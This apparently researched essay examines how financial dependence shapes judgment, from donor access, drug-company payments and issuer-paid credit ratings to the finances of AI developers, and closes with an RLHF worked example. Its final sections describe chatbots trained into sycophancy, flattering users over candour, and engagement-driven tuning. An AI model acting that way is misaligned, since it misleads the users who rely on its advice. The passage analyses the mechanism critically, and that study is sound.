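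The emails did not suggest that the visitors had given to that particular member, so the offices had no known favour to repay. Staff may have hoped for a future donation or wanted to keep the money from an opponent. They may also have taken the mention of donors as a sign that CREDO cared more about this bill. Kalla and Broockman accept this explanation as possible, but add that groups without donors would still be at a disadvantage, since they cannot send the same signal.

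The experiment supports Thompson's view that money typically buys access, but it provides very little evidence about how that access affects policy. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and the House never voted on it.

A more recent natural experiment suggests that major donors affect elections and legislative work as well as meetings. *Unobserved Contributions and Political Influence* (Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened to House candidates after the deaths of 278 leading donors between 2008 and 2018. A donor's death is unrelated to how the candidate votes, so studying deaths avoids the problem that donors choose candidates who already agree with them. Losing a top donor lowered a candidate's chance of election by about 2.8 percentage points. Those who won moved closer to their party and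 worked on a narrower range of subjects. While the donor was alive, about half of legislators sponsored bills with provisions relevant to one of the donor's companies, and about three-quarters of these legislators stopped doing so after the death. That last figure is hard to interpret alone, because legislators also change subjects while their donors are alive.

The size of the donor's own contributions did not explain these effects. They were stronger for prominent donors, whose deaths also changed what other people gave. Battaglini and colleagues conclude that a recorded contribution is often only the visible part of a relationship that also brings in other money and contacts. If so, studies that count dollars will underestimate the dependence.

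### Doctors and free lunches

Drug and device companies pay American doctors more than $2 billion a year, mostly in meals, travel, and speaking and consulting fees. *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) analysed prescriptions by 279,669 doctors to patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. The typical payment was a meal worth less than $20. Doctors who had received a single meal promoting a drug were more likely to prescribe it rather than its rivals. The odds were 18 per cent higher for rosuvastatin, which lowers cholesterol, and more than twice as high for the antidepressant desvenlafaxine.

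A correlation between payments and prescriptions doesn't prove that payments change prescribing, since sales representatives have every reason to buy lunch for doctors who already like their product. *Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* compared 102,590 doctors matched on their characteristics. Those whom insulin makers paid in 2016 averaged about 58 more insulin claims in 2017 than those who received nothing. But the paid doctors' claims had grown by only 2.4 more than the other doctors' since 2016, so most of the gap already existed that year.

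Studies that track timing still find an effect. Carey, Lieber and Miller (2021), in *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D*, found that doctors prescribed more of a drug in the months just after its maker paid them, although their prescribing had not been diverging from that of unpaid doctors beforehand. Medical Xpress (2020) reported that sales of the drug rose by an average of 4 per cent in the following year. This is less than some earlier studies had suggested, but still a good return for the company when the payment is a meal.

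Selling more of a drug does not by itself corrupt medicine. Companies defend these visits as education, and the payments would serve patients if doctors learned about better treatments. Carey told Medical Xpress that the team took this claim seriously and found no evidence for it. The team also found little damage. The quality of the drugs doctors prescribed hardly changed, and when a major drug lost its patent, paid doctors switched patients to the cheap generic as fast as unpaid doctors did.

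Cancer care gives more reason for concern. Mitchell, Dusetzina and colleagues (2023), in *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs*, looked at drugs that guidelines discourage or that cost more without working better. One was denosumab, a bone drug, for men whose prostate cancer still responded to hormone treatment. Nearly 50 per cent of patients got the drug when their oncologist had recently received payments from its maker (a median total of $63), compared with 31 per cent when the oncologist had not.

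Mitchell and colleagues then compared each oncologist's decisions after a recent payment with their decisions at other times. The difference for denosumab fell from about 17.5 percentage points to 7.4. For nab-paclitaxel, an expensive version of an older chemotherapy drug, it fell from 7.6 points to 1.7. For drugs that boost white blood cells, it almost disappeared, and for branded drugs with a cheaper equivalent there was no clear effect. The smaller figures are more reliable because they exclude any fixed difference between oncologists who take payments and those who do not. But they may be too small, because if payments in earlier years had already formed a habit, this method would exclude its effect along with the oncologist's other fixed traits.

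Carey, Daly and Li (2024), in *Nothing for Something*, found a similar pattern for cancer drugs that doctors administer themselves. Prescribing rose 4 per cent in the year after a payment, starting in the month of the payment, and patients lived no longer as a result. Together these studies are good evidence that small payments cause small shifts in prescribing, but weaker evidence that the shifts often harm patients.

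### Sponsored trials and review deadlines

A drug company's influence can also begin earlier, when it pays for the research that doctors rely on. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by source of funding. Industry-funded studies were 27 per cent more likely to report that the product worked and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

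Manufacturers may get good results without any bias if they fund trials of promising products, while a public funder might be more willing to test a product that is less likely to work. The review cannot rule this out, because sponsors were not assigned to studies at random. But it also found that conclusions matched results less often in industry studies than in others. The promise of the products does not explain this, because a report on a good drug can still limit its conclusions to what the trial found.

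The reviewers also checked for common flaws such as poor randomisation, patients dropping out and unreported results. Industry studies were no worse on any of these, and were better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who had received which treatment. If there is a bias, it must enter in ways that standard checks miss. A sponsor could, for instance, compare its drug with a weak rival or choose a question likely to favour its product. Each choice can be lawful and each trial technically sound, so an inspector who examined one trial at a time might find nothing wrong.

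Regulators can depend on industry too. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that help fund the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of new drugs, and in return the agency has worked to deadlines for its decisions. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter et al., 2012) found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems later, including withdrawals and severe warnings. Agency officials had disputed the data in an earlier version. The finding is a correlation, and difficult applications may both take longer to review and carry more risk. A deadline can cut short the last stage of deliberation even if no reviewer favours a company. Thompson's tendency test is meant to detect this kind of damage to procedure.

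### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They once charged the investors who read the ratings, but in the early 1970s the two largest, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), began to charge the companies that issue the bonds. The new customers wanted high ratings because a better rating lets a company borrow at a lower interest rate.

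Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A general improvement in the bonds would have raised both agencies' ratings, so it cannot explain why the gap closed.

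S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a category, which saved an issuer about a tenth of a percentage point in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. This selectivity is the best evidence that the fees affected its judgment.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) accepts that ratings became more optimistic under issuer-pay but argues that they also improved. A company that pays an agency has a contract with it and may share information that outsiders never see. Consistent with this, the more optimistic ratings predicted higher future profits, and agencies that charged issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default than agencies that charged investors.

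Both accounts could be true. Access to private information could make an agency better at ranking borrowers, while the fees made its ratings slightly too generous to those that paid most. The ratings do establish that a change of payer can change professional judgments within a few years, without any bribe. It is still unclear whether this change made the judgments worse. Charging investors would not guarantee neutrality either, since investors have positions to protect. In a study described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants' ratings leaned towards the paying investor's position, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors.

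### How honest people shift

Most of the people in these studies would probably have been insulted by the suggestion that they had been bought. Psychologists explain how their judgment could have shifted anyway by pointing to self-serving bias, people's tendency to see whatever benefits them as fair or true.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of participants the papers from a lawsuit over a road accident, assigned one to each side, and asked them to negotiate a settlement. The researchers also paid participants for accurately guessing what a judge had awarded. When participants knew their side before reading the papers, 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent when they learned it afterwards. Both groups had the same evidence and the same reason to be accurate, so knowing one's side seems to have affected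 how people read the evidence. Someone biased in this way can be sincere, because the evidence really does seem to them to favour their side.

Don Moore and colleagues (2006) applied this idea to auditors in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. An auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of investors, but the company pays the fee and can hire a different auditor. Moore and colleagues argued that the main danger was moral seduction, their term for a gradual process in which professionals do not notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. They considered this a greater danger than deliberate decisions to approve false accounts.

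Suppose a client wants to count some revenue a few weeks early. The rules are vague and the sum is small, so the auditor agrees. The next year the client asks for slightly more, and the auditor compares the request with what was acceptable last time rather than with what the rules were meant to allow. By the fourth year the accounts are seriously misleading, but an auditor who objects must admit that the earlier approvals were mistakes. The same auditor might have refused if the client had asked for the whole amount in the first year. Personal contact makes refusal harder. Thompson gives the example of auditors who share offices with the company they audit, while the investors who would suffer are strangers.

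People are bad at telling whether dependence has biased their own judgment. A systematic review, *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically*, reports that doctors who received more gifts were more likely to believe that sales representatives did not affect their prescribing. According to The University of Chicago Magazine's *Under the influence*, Lessig compares academics who know the research on conflicts of interest, but think it doesn't apply to them, to teenagers who are certain that three beers do not impair their driving.

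The field studies measured decisions, not the reasoning behind them. Congressional schedulers may have favoured donors deliberately. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that doctors may respond less to the lunch than to the sales talk that comes with it, which would make the problem one-sided information more than gratitude. *The Cost of Influence*, a study of payments and diabetes drugs, describes the mechanisms behind doctors' responses as poorly understood. Moral seduction plausibly explains how honest professionals gradually become biased, but the evidence that money shifts decisions is stronger than the evidence for any one explanation of why.

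### What would have to be similar in an AI company

None of these studies involved an AI developer, so each result carries over only if the conditions behind it are also present there.

The access experiment depended on senior people's time being scarce and on gatekeepers knowing which visitors had money. A developer would be similar if the managers who decide how a chatbot behaves met its largest business customers regularly, while complaints from ordinary users went to a support queue. It would take further evidence to show that this unequal access changed the chatbot, and Kalla and Broockman had no such evidence for legislation either. A company may properly favour its best customers, whereas a member of Congress is supposed to represent people who have given nothing, so unequal access to a developer matters more if it has promised to serve everyone.

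The sugar votes brought a large gain to a few firms and a tiny loss to each member of the public. A change that made a chatbot more profitable but its advice slightly worse would follow the same pattern if users could not easily notice the difference. The comparison would fail if the change annoyed business customers who could move to a competitor, because the developer would then have a commercial reason to reverse it.

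In the prescribing studies, an outside company paid individuals who had wide discretion to choose between similar products. A developer's employees usually depend on the company itself, through their salaries and often through shares. That dependence may influence their judgment more than a $20 lunch would, but a 4 per cent rise in prescriptions is no basis for estimating how much more. The studies would be a closer guide to the behaviour of an employee who chooses between suppliers and regularly accepts hospitality from one of them.

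Sponsored drug trials are the closest match. A developer that tests its own model can choose the tests, the comparison models and the wording of the report, much as a drug company can. If Cochrane's findings carry over, the tests could be technically sound even though their selection or the written conclusions favoured the product. The comparison weakens if someone independent sets the tests and passing scores in advance.

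The findings on drug approvals would apply to AI developers only if safety staff faced a deadline they could not easily move, such as a public launch date, and the company's income depended on meeting it. Researchers could then test whether models approved just before a deadline caused more trouble than others. They would have far fewer cases than Carpenter and colleagues had, because developers release few major models and change their methods between releases.

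A safety team inside a developer resembles a rating agency paid by the issuer, since its income comes from the business it assesses. It may also have the advantage Bonsall describes, of seeing information that outsiders cannot. But bonds default often enough for investors to find out which agencies are too generous. If a safety team underestimates the chance of a rare disaster, years may pass before anyone can tell, so fear of being proved wrong would restrain the team less.

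Moral seduction can occur only when people with a stake in the answer judge ambiguous evidence through a series of small decisions, each of which becomes the standard for the next. Staff who decide whether a worrying test result should delay a release could easily be in that position. The training process has no career or client to protect, so moral seduction does not apply to it. If training makes a chatbot flatter its users, the cause must be what the training objective rewards and how people chose that objective.

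## What AI developers depend on for money, computing power and staff

An AI developer's staff depend on the company for their pay, and the company needs customers, investors, cloud providers and chip makers, any of which can withdraw its money or supplies. Their influence depends on how badly the developer needs what they provide and how quickly it could find a replacement.

### Customers and investors

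OpenAI told its investors that revenue rose by nearly half in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Wall Street Journal's account, puts the operating loss at $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. The $10.9 billion excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares. Business customers now bring in more than half of the revenue, and the loss on each dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09. A company with losses this large still depends on investors, who can refuse to put in more money.

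Anthropic is closer to covering its costs from revenue. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports from the company's 2 November filing that third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. An operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million, which Anthropic attributes mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice and a $2.0 billion charge for matching charitable donations. The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that this was an accounting effect of Anthropic's rising value, which increased the recorded cost of notes that convert into its shares. Mowshowitz puts its cash in hand at $131 billion.

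About 80 per cent of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay based on how much they use its models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Many of these customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Around 250 of them each brought in more than $10 million over twelve months, which gives senior managers an obvious reason to listen to their requests.

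Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams, by contrast, belong to companies that fund AI research from their other businesses, mainly advertising, and run their own data centres. No outside investor could quickly cut off their funding, and Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta. But the parent company decides how much money and computing power its researchers get, and whether their models go into its products. The heads of advertising and research have the same boss, so if they disagree over a more cautious model that would earn less, outsiders may never learn of it.

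### Computing bills

Anthropic has agreed to spend about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, an average of about $45 billion a year, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. About $121.3 billion of this is committed to Google's cloud, and Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI subsidiary are also large suppliers. Anthropic owes much of this money even if customers make little use of its models. By comparison, Kahn reports that in June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue that it had not yet earned. The company tells investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments.

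Long contracts reduce a developer's dependence on its cloud provider, because the provider cannot easily threaten to withdraw capacity it has promised and would lose a very large customer if it withdrew it. The provider has more power when a developer needs extra capacity at short notice, which is why Anthropic's short-term contracts in the third quarter cost much more than its long-term ones.

The same contracts also make it expensive to delay a model over safety concerns. If a worrying test result led Anthropic to hold back a model for six months, it would still have to pay for computing while earning nothing from that model. It could probably afford one such delay with the cash it has. Repeated delays would be harder, and managers know this when they decide how worrying a result is.

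Outsiders cannot easily map these relationships. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and identified eighteen ties. Anthropic and the partner named each other in only four cases. Akamai, which hosts computing capacity, disclosed that Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to it, but Anthropic's prospectus does not mention Akamai.

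### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the offering had closed. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, and the company received about $91.6 billion of the proceeds. Demand was strong. Two days before trading began, Anthropic had planned to sell only 825 million shares, at $70 to $78 each. OpenAI is also preparing to list its shares.

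In a separate sale at the same price, seven companies bought another $26.0 billion of Anthropic shares. They were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC, all of which make chips, sell cloud computing or do both. Google owns part of Anthropic, rents it computing power and competes with it through Google DeepMind.

These seven companies hold Anthropic's Class N shares, which have no vote. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also gives the company's founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and lets a trust elect most of the directors. Neither outsiders nor suppliers can take over Anthropic by buying its shares on the market. This protects the company against shareholders, but it does not limit the power suppliers have over Anthropic as a customer, because that power does not come from votes.

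### What each party can withhold

The same kinds of dependence recur at most developers, in different proportions.

| Party | What it can withhold | Decisions this could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Usage fees, often at short notice | Prices, reliability, which requests a model refuses |
| Subscribers | Monthly fees | A chatbot's manner and features |
| Advertisers | Advertising income | What appears beside an answer, and possibly the answer |
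| Cloud and chip companies | Extra capacity, good prices, further investment | The size and timing of training runs |
| Investors | New capital | Spending on work that earns nothing, release dates |
| Employees | Skills that few people have | Choice of leaders, direction of research |
| Governments | Contracts and permission to sell | Military and surveillance uses |

The US government has recently used its power over Anthropic. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, after Anthropic refused to let its models be used for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has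 asked the full court to rehear the case. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or give up purchases.

Anthropic kept its restrictions and accepted the consequences. The table lists possible pressures, and the dispute shows that a company can resist one. Refusing would have been much harder for a developer that got half its income from the Pentagon.

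### Amoral drift

Economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the process by which market pressure strips a listed company of its social aims. They argue that this can happen even when shareholders care about those aims. Suppose a company with a million small shareholders stays out of a profitable but polluting business. A bidder who plans to pollute offers each of them $10 a share above the market price. Every shareholder might be willing to give up $10 to keep the company clean. But one person's refusal will almost certainly not stop the takeover, so nobody who sells feels responsible for it, and nearly everyone sells. Directors who expect such a bid start polluting first, to make the company too expensive for the bidder and keep their jobs. Many directors also believe that the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value, so the drift can happen without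 a bidder.

Hart and Zingales proposed taking power away from dispersed shareholders, for instance through special voting shares or a board like that of a charitable foundation. OpenAI and Anthropic both did something similar. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned chapter published by the Harvard Law Review in 2025, argues that they may have guarded against the wrong people. While an ordinary shareholder can vote or sell, a cloud provider can stop a developer from operating, and so can employees if enough of them leave. The chapter calls those with this power "superstakeholders" if they also own shares.

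Owning shares changes what employees and suppliers want. An engineer on a salary has reason to prefer a stable employer, and a supplier waiting for payment has reason to prefer a cautious customer. Both lose if the company fails, and neither gains much if it becomes fifty times more valuable. If they own shares, however, a risky strategy could also make them rich. Employees at most companies also have to worry that the pursuit of profit will hold down their wages or lead to layoffs, but skilled AI researchers can find new work quickly. Startups pay in shares because they have little cash, so the companies that most need scarce staff and computing power are also the most likely to create superstakeholders.

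This theory predicts that a mission-driven board can be protected from shareholders and still be unable to act. OpenAI's board came close to testing this prediction in November 2023.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had no shareholders and no duty to make a profit. It dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Helen Toner, one of the board's members, later said the aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. Within days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him were gone.

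| Party | What it controlled | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit board | The appointment of the chief executive | Dismissed Altman, then accepted his return |
| Employees | The skills needed to build the models | Nearly all threatened to resign and join Microsoft |
| Microsoft | Computing power, investment and alternative jobs | Promised jobs to all OpenAI employees and helped negotiate Altman's return |
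| Outside investors | Cash for employees' shares | Began to pull out of a planned purchase and considered valuing the shares at zero |

Much of Microsoft's investment reportedly took the form of credit for its own cloud service. Altman had said earlier that year that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. But Microsoft's job offers may have mattered more. The board had the legal right to choose a chief executive, but it couldn't make employees work for that person, and the offers let them threaten to leave without risking their careers. The offers also meant that Microsoft would keep the staff even if OpenAI collapsed.

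Employees had a clear financial interest. They had received shares but few chances to sell them, and the dismissal put a planned sale in doubt. The sale went ahead in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

This fits the superstakeholder theory well but does not prove it, and the chapter describes parts of its account as speculation. Employees may have signed the letter of protest for reasons other than money. They may have trusted Altman, thought the board had explained itself badly, or believed OpenAI would serve its mission better with him in charge. Comparing employees who had many shares with those who had few could help separate the effect of money from that of loyalty, but almost everyone signed, which leaves little variation to study.

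Thompson's tendency test can be applied without knowing anyone's motives. The board's power to remove the chief executive was the main procedure that protected OpenAI's purpose from commercial pressure. After November 2023, any director could see that using this power against the wishes of employees and Microsoft might destroy the company. This knowledge weakened the procedure, even if the dismissal was a mistake and everyone who opposed it meant well.

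The theory is more relevant to Anthropic now that the company is listed, although its founders can block a takeover. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has more than 5,000 employees and that its market value closed at about $1.76 trillion on the first day of trading, then slipped closer to $1 trillion. Many employees can now see from hour to hour how a company decision affects their own wealth. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as giving the founders and employees together the power to overrule the trust that elects most directors.

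Some employees plan to give much of their money away. They can want the company to grow as much as employees who plan to keep theirs, because a higher share price makes their gifts larger.

Employees can also use their power for safety. Seven people left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, mainly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously enough. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned over the company's approach to safety and later spoke at a protest outside its offices. But a developer can replace one researcher. The threat at OpenAI worked because nearly everybody made it at once, and few things besides a shared financial interest can unite a whole workforce in a weekend.

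### Advertising in ChatGPT

In February 2026 OpenAI began to show advertisements in ChatGPT. Altman had once called the idea "unsettling" and promised to use it only as a last resort (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). At launch, American users on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan saw advertisements below some answers. The advertisements were labelled and chosen to fit the subject of the conversation, so someone who asked for a recipe might see one for groceries.

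OpenAI's rule is that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and it says it keeps conversations private from advertisers. Zoë Hitzig, an economist and researcher at OpenAI, resigned over the policy and explained why in the New York Times that February. Hitzig did not object to all advertising and expected the first version to follow the rule, but worried that later versions might not, because OpenAI was building a business that would give it strong reasons to break the rule. Hitzig also pointed out that people had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and beliefs, believing that it had no other agenda.

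This objection is close to Lessig's because it concerns a dependence and doesn't accuse anyone of dishonesty. The nearest precedent is the credit rating agencies, whose ratings rose after they began to charge the companies they rated. Bond issuers paid for the rating itself, however, while advertisers in ChatGPT pay for space beside its answers, and OpenAI's rule is supposed to keep the two separate. Newspapers have long separated reporters from the people who sell advertising in a similar way, and the separation holds best at papers that can afford to lose an advertiser.

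OpenAI can afford that at present. It said in August 2026 that advertising was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. That is about $250 million a quarter, or roughly 2.5 per cent of its third-quarter revenue. Quarterly revenue rose by more than $3 billion, so advertising can explain less than a tenth of the increase, not most of it as Landymore suggests when he attributes OpenAI's recent growth to breaking its promise about advertising. Advertisers do not yet have much to threaten OpenAI with, but the same rule would cost far more to keep if their share reached a third of revenue.

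The rule also covers only the most obvious danger, an answer that favours a sponsor. OpenAI can show more advertisements in longer conversations, so it has a reason to keep people talking even if no advertiser ever affects a recommendation. OpenAI says that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, but the placement of advertisements does not show whether engagement signals enter training anyway.

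Researchers could check the rule much as they studied the rating agencies. They would ask the same model identical questions about, say, running shoes before and after one maker starts to advertise, using accounts that show advertisements and accounts that do not. If the maker's shoes became more prominent only on the accounts with advertisements, the rule would have failed. If they became more prominent on both, the explanation might be better shoes, more publicity, or a change to the model that affected everyone. A change to the model would be the hardest to detect, because a developer trains one model for many kinds of user.

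### Whether paying customers make models better

Dependence on customers has a good side, because people who pay for a model can stop paying when it makes mistakes. Anthropic's customers can do so almost at once. Its revenue grew by 144 per cent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but by only 47 per cent from the second to the third. Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals', and notes that users disliked several of them. Seasonal changes in demand and rules about keeping customers' data may also have contributed, so this is weak evidence about the size of the effect, though businesses spending millions of dollars on a product very likely care whether it works.

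Customers discipline AI developers well on reliability, unevenly on honesty and badly on harm to third parties. They can punish only what they notice. A company that buys a model to write software will find out when the software breaks, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job may never find out that the advice was poor, and may prefer a chatbot that approved of the plan. Customers also have little reason to leave a developer because its model is dangerous to other people. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions, and stopped buying when it did not get them.

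Revenue also pays for safety research. Much of that research requires access to the most advanced models, which cost more than any charity is likely to provide. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing power for developing future models, about four times what it spent on serving customers. OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations, and said it brought in investors because donations were not enough. Anthropic also claims that commercial success lets it start "a race to the top on safety" in which rivals have to match its standards.

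The first part of this argument is convincing, because a company with no money could not study advanced models closely, let alone influence how others build them. But the $9.7 billion covers all research on future models, including work to make them more capable, so it doesn't show how much the company spends on safety. And the claim about a race to the top gives the company a reason to treat any increase in revenue as good for its mission. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, says that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to cause a catastrophe. They may be wrong, but high sales would not show that.

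### Ordinary and improper dependence

Every developer depends on somebody, so a complaint of institutional corruption has to be that a dependence conflicts with the intended one, as Lessig requires. One way to tell is to look at what happens when the developer does what its purpose requires. If it corrects a false answer and a business customer stays because the model is better, the two dependences agree. They conflict if the customer leaves because the developer declined to add a harmful feature, and the developer's response then shows which dependence it puts first.

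By this standard, most of what developers owe their suppliers is ordinary. Anthropic can pay Google for computing power and still decide for itself when a model is ready. The dependence would become improper if Google offered scarce capacity on condition that Anthropic release a model by a certain date. It would also become improper if Google stated no condition but Anthropic's managers began to shorten tests because they expected to need Google's help.

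In 2023, OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft and its own employees gave people with an interest in growth a practical veto over the board, the one body whose job was to put the mission first. Such a veto is improper even if its holders use it wisely, because the board can protect the mission only when they agree. Developers can reduce their dependence on any one supplier by using several, as Anthropic does, but they cannot do the same with staff because they cannot keep a second workforce in reserve.

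Advertising in ChatGPT is a borderline case. It pays for a service that many people could not otherwise afford, and advertisers provide too little of OpenAI's income to dictate much. But users cannot tell whether an advertisement has changed the answer above it. Business customers usually bear the harm of bad answers themselves and can stop paying, whereas users of the ad-supported service have no payment to withhold because advertisers pay for it.

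## How approval and engagement enter the training objective

People who use a free chatbot have no payment to withhold, but they still give the developer information when they click thumbs up or down, choose between two answers, ask for another attempt, keep talking, and return the next day or stay away. Developers collect these signals partly to find out whether the product works. If a company that needs more users also trains on them, it can end up with a more flattering model even if no one there wanted one.

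### From comparisons to scores

The later stage of training usually starts with example answers. People or existing models write them, and the new model trains to imitate them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then adds judgments. In the standard version, paid raters read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer fits a reward model to many such choices, using a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

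P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, and r(A) and r(B) are the scores the reward model gives them. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), converts the difference between the scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. The formula has no term for the rater's reasons, so picking an answer because it is flattering raises its score as much as picking it because it is correct.

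Further training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. A reward model is unreliable on answers very different from those the raters saw, so developers usually subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model. The strength of the penalty is called β (beta). If training fully succeeds, the probability of each answer is:

p(answer) ∝ p₀(answer) × exp(r(answer) / β)

Here p₀ is the starting probability, and ∝ means "proportional to", since the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The exponential comes from the penalty, which for each answer is β times the logarithm of p/p₀. At the optimum, score minus penalty is the same for every answer, since otherwise the model could do better by shifting probability from one answer to another. Solving for p gives the formula.

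### How a small preference grows

Suppose a chatbot can give either a flattering answer or a candid one, and the two are equally good in every other way. Before this stage of training, it flatters 20 per cent of the time. Raters prefer the flattering answer in 60 per cent of comparisons, so the scores that best fit their choices differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(ln(1.5)/0.1), or about 58. The odds go from 4 to 1 against flattery to about 14 to 1 in favour, so the chatbot now flatters 93.5 per cent of the time, even though nobody chose flattery as a goal.

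| Comparisons in which raters prefer flattery | Gap in reward | Flattery after training, β = 1 | Flattery after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.405 | 14.3% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 51% | 0.040 | 20.6% | 27.2% |
| 55% | 0.201 | 23.4% | 65.0% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 27.3% | 93.5% |

The same arithmetic nearly eliminates flattery when raters lean towards candour, so the method amplifies whichever preference they have. The degree of amplification depends on β, a setting that engineers choose for technical reasons and users never see.

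In practice, training rarely reaches the optimum, and answers differ in many ways, so a preference for accuracy can outweigh a preference for agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira et al., 2026) gives a general condition, which is roughly that training increases agreement with users if, among the answers the starting model would give, those that endorse the user's view score higher on average than the rest. If flattering answers are usually wrong, they may score badly overall, and training would then reduce them. The risk of sycophancy is greatest on questions where raters cannot easily check the answer or where there is no correct answer.

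Older evidence suggests that raters do lean towards agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and showed that people's recorded choices favoured responses matching a user's views. Perez and colleagues had already observed that larger models tended to be more sycophantic. Neither result shows how much sycophancy comes from these judgments and how much comes from the text the model was first trained to predict, which contains plenty of flattery.

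### Where a commercial measure can enter

None of this requires a commercial motive, since a charity that trained a chatbot on raters' choices could get the same result. But a developer makes several decisions in the process, and a commercial measure could influence the model through each one.

| Stage | What the developer decides | How a commercial measure can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | The manner to imitate | Choosing a tone that keeps people chatting |
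| Judgments | Whose reactions count | Using thumbs, retries or continued conversations |
| Reward | How much weight each signal gets | Raising the weight of signals that go with heavier use |
| Training | How far to depart from the starting model | Training longer against a score that predicts use |
| Usage tests | Which finished version to release | Choosing the version that brings most people back |

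Users' feedback is free, and users are in some ways better judges than paid raters because they know what they wanted. But a developer can tell paid raters to check facts and mark down flattery, whereas users give feedback for their own reasons, often before they know whether the advice was good.

The usage test, or A/B test, is the easiest stage to overlook because it comes after training. The developer gives different versions of the product to different groups of users and compares what they do. A company that repeatedly releases the version that brings the most people back is selecting for return visits, even if the reward never includes a measure of use. Choosing among a few versions shapes the model much less than millions of adjustments during training, but the effects can accumulate when each release becomes the starting point for the next.

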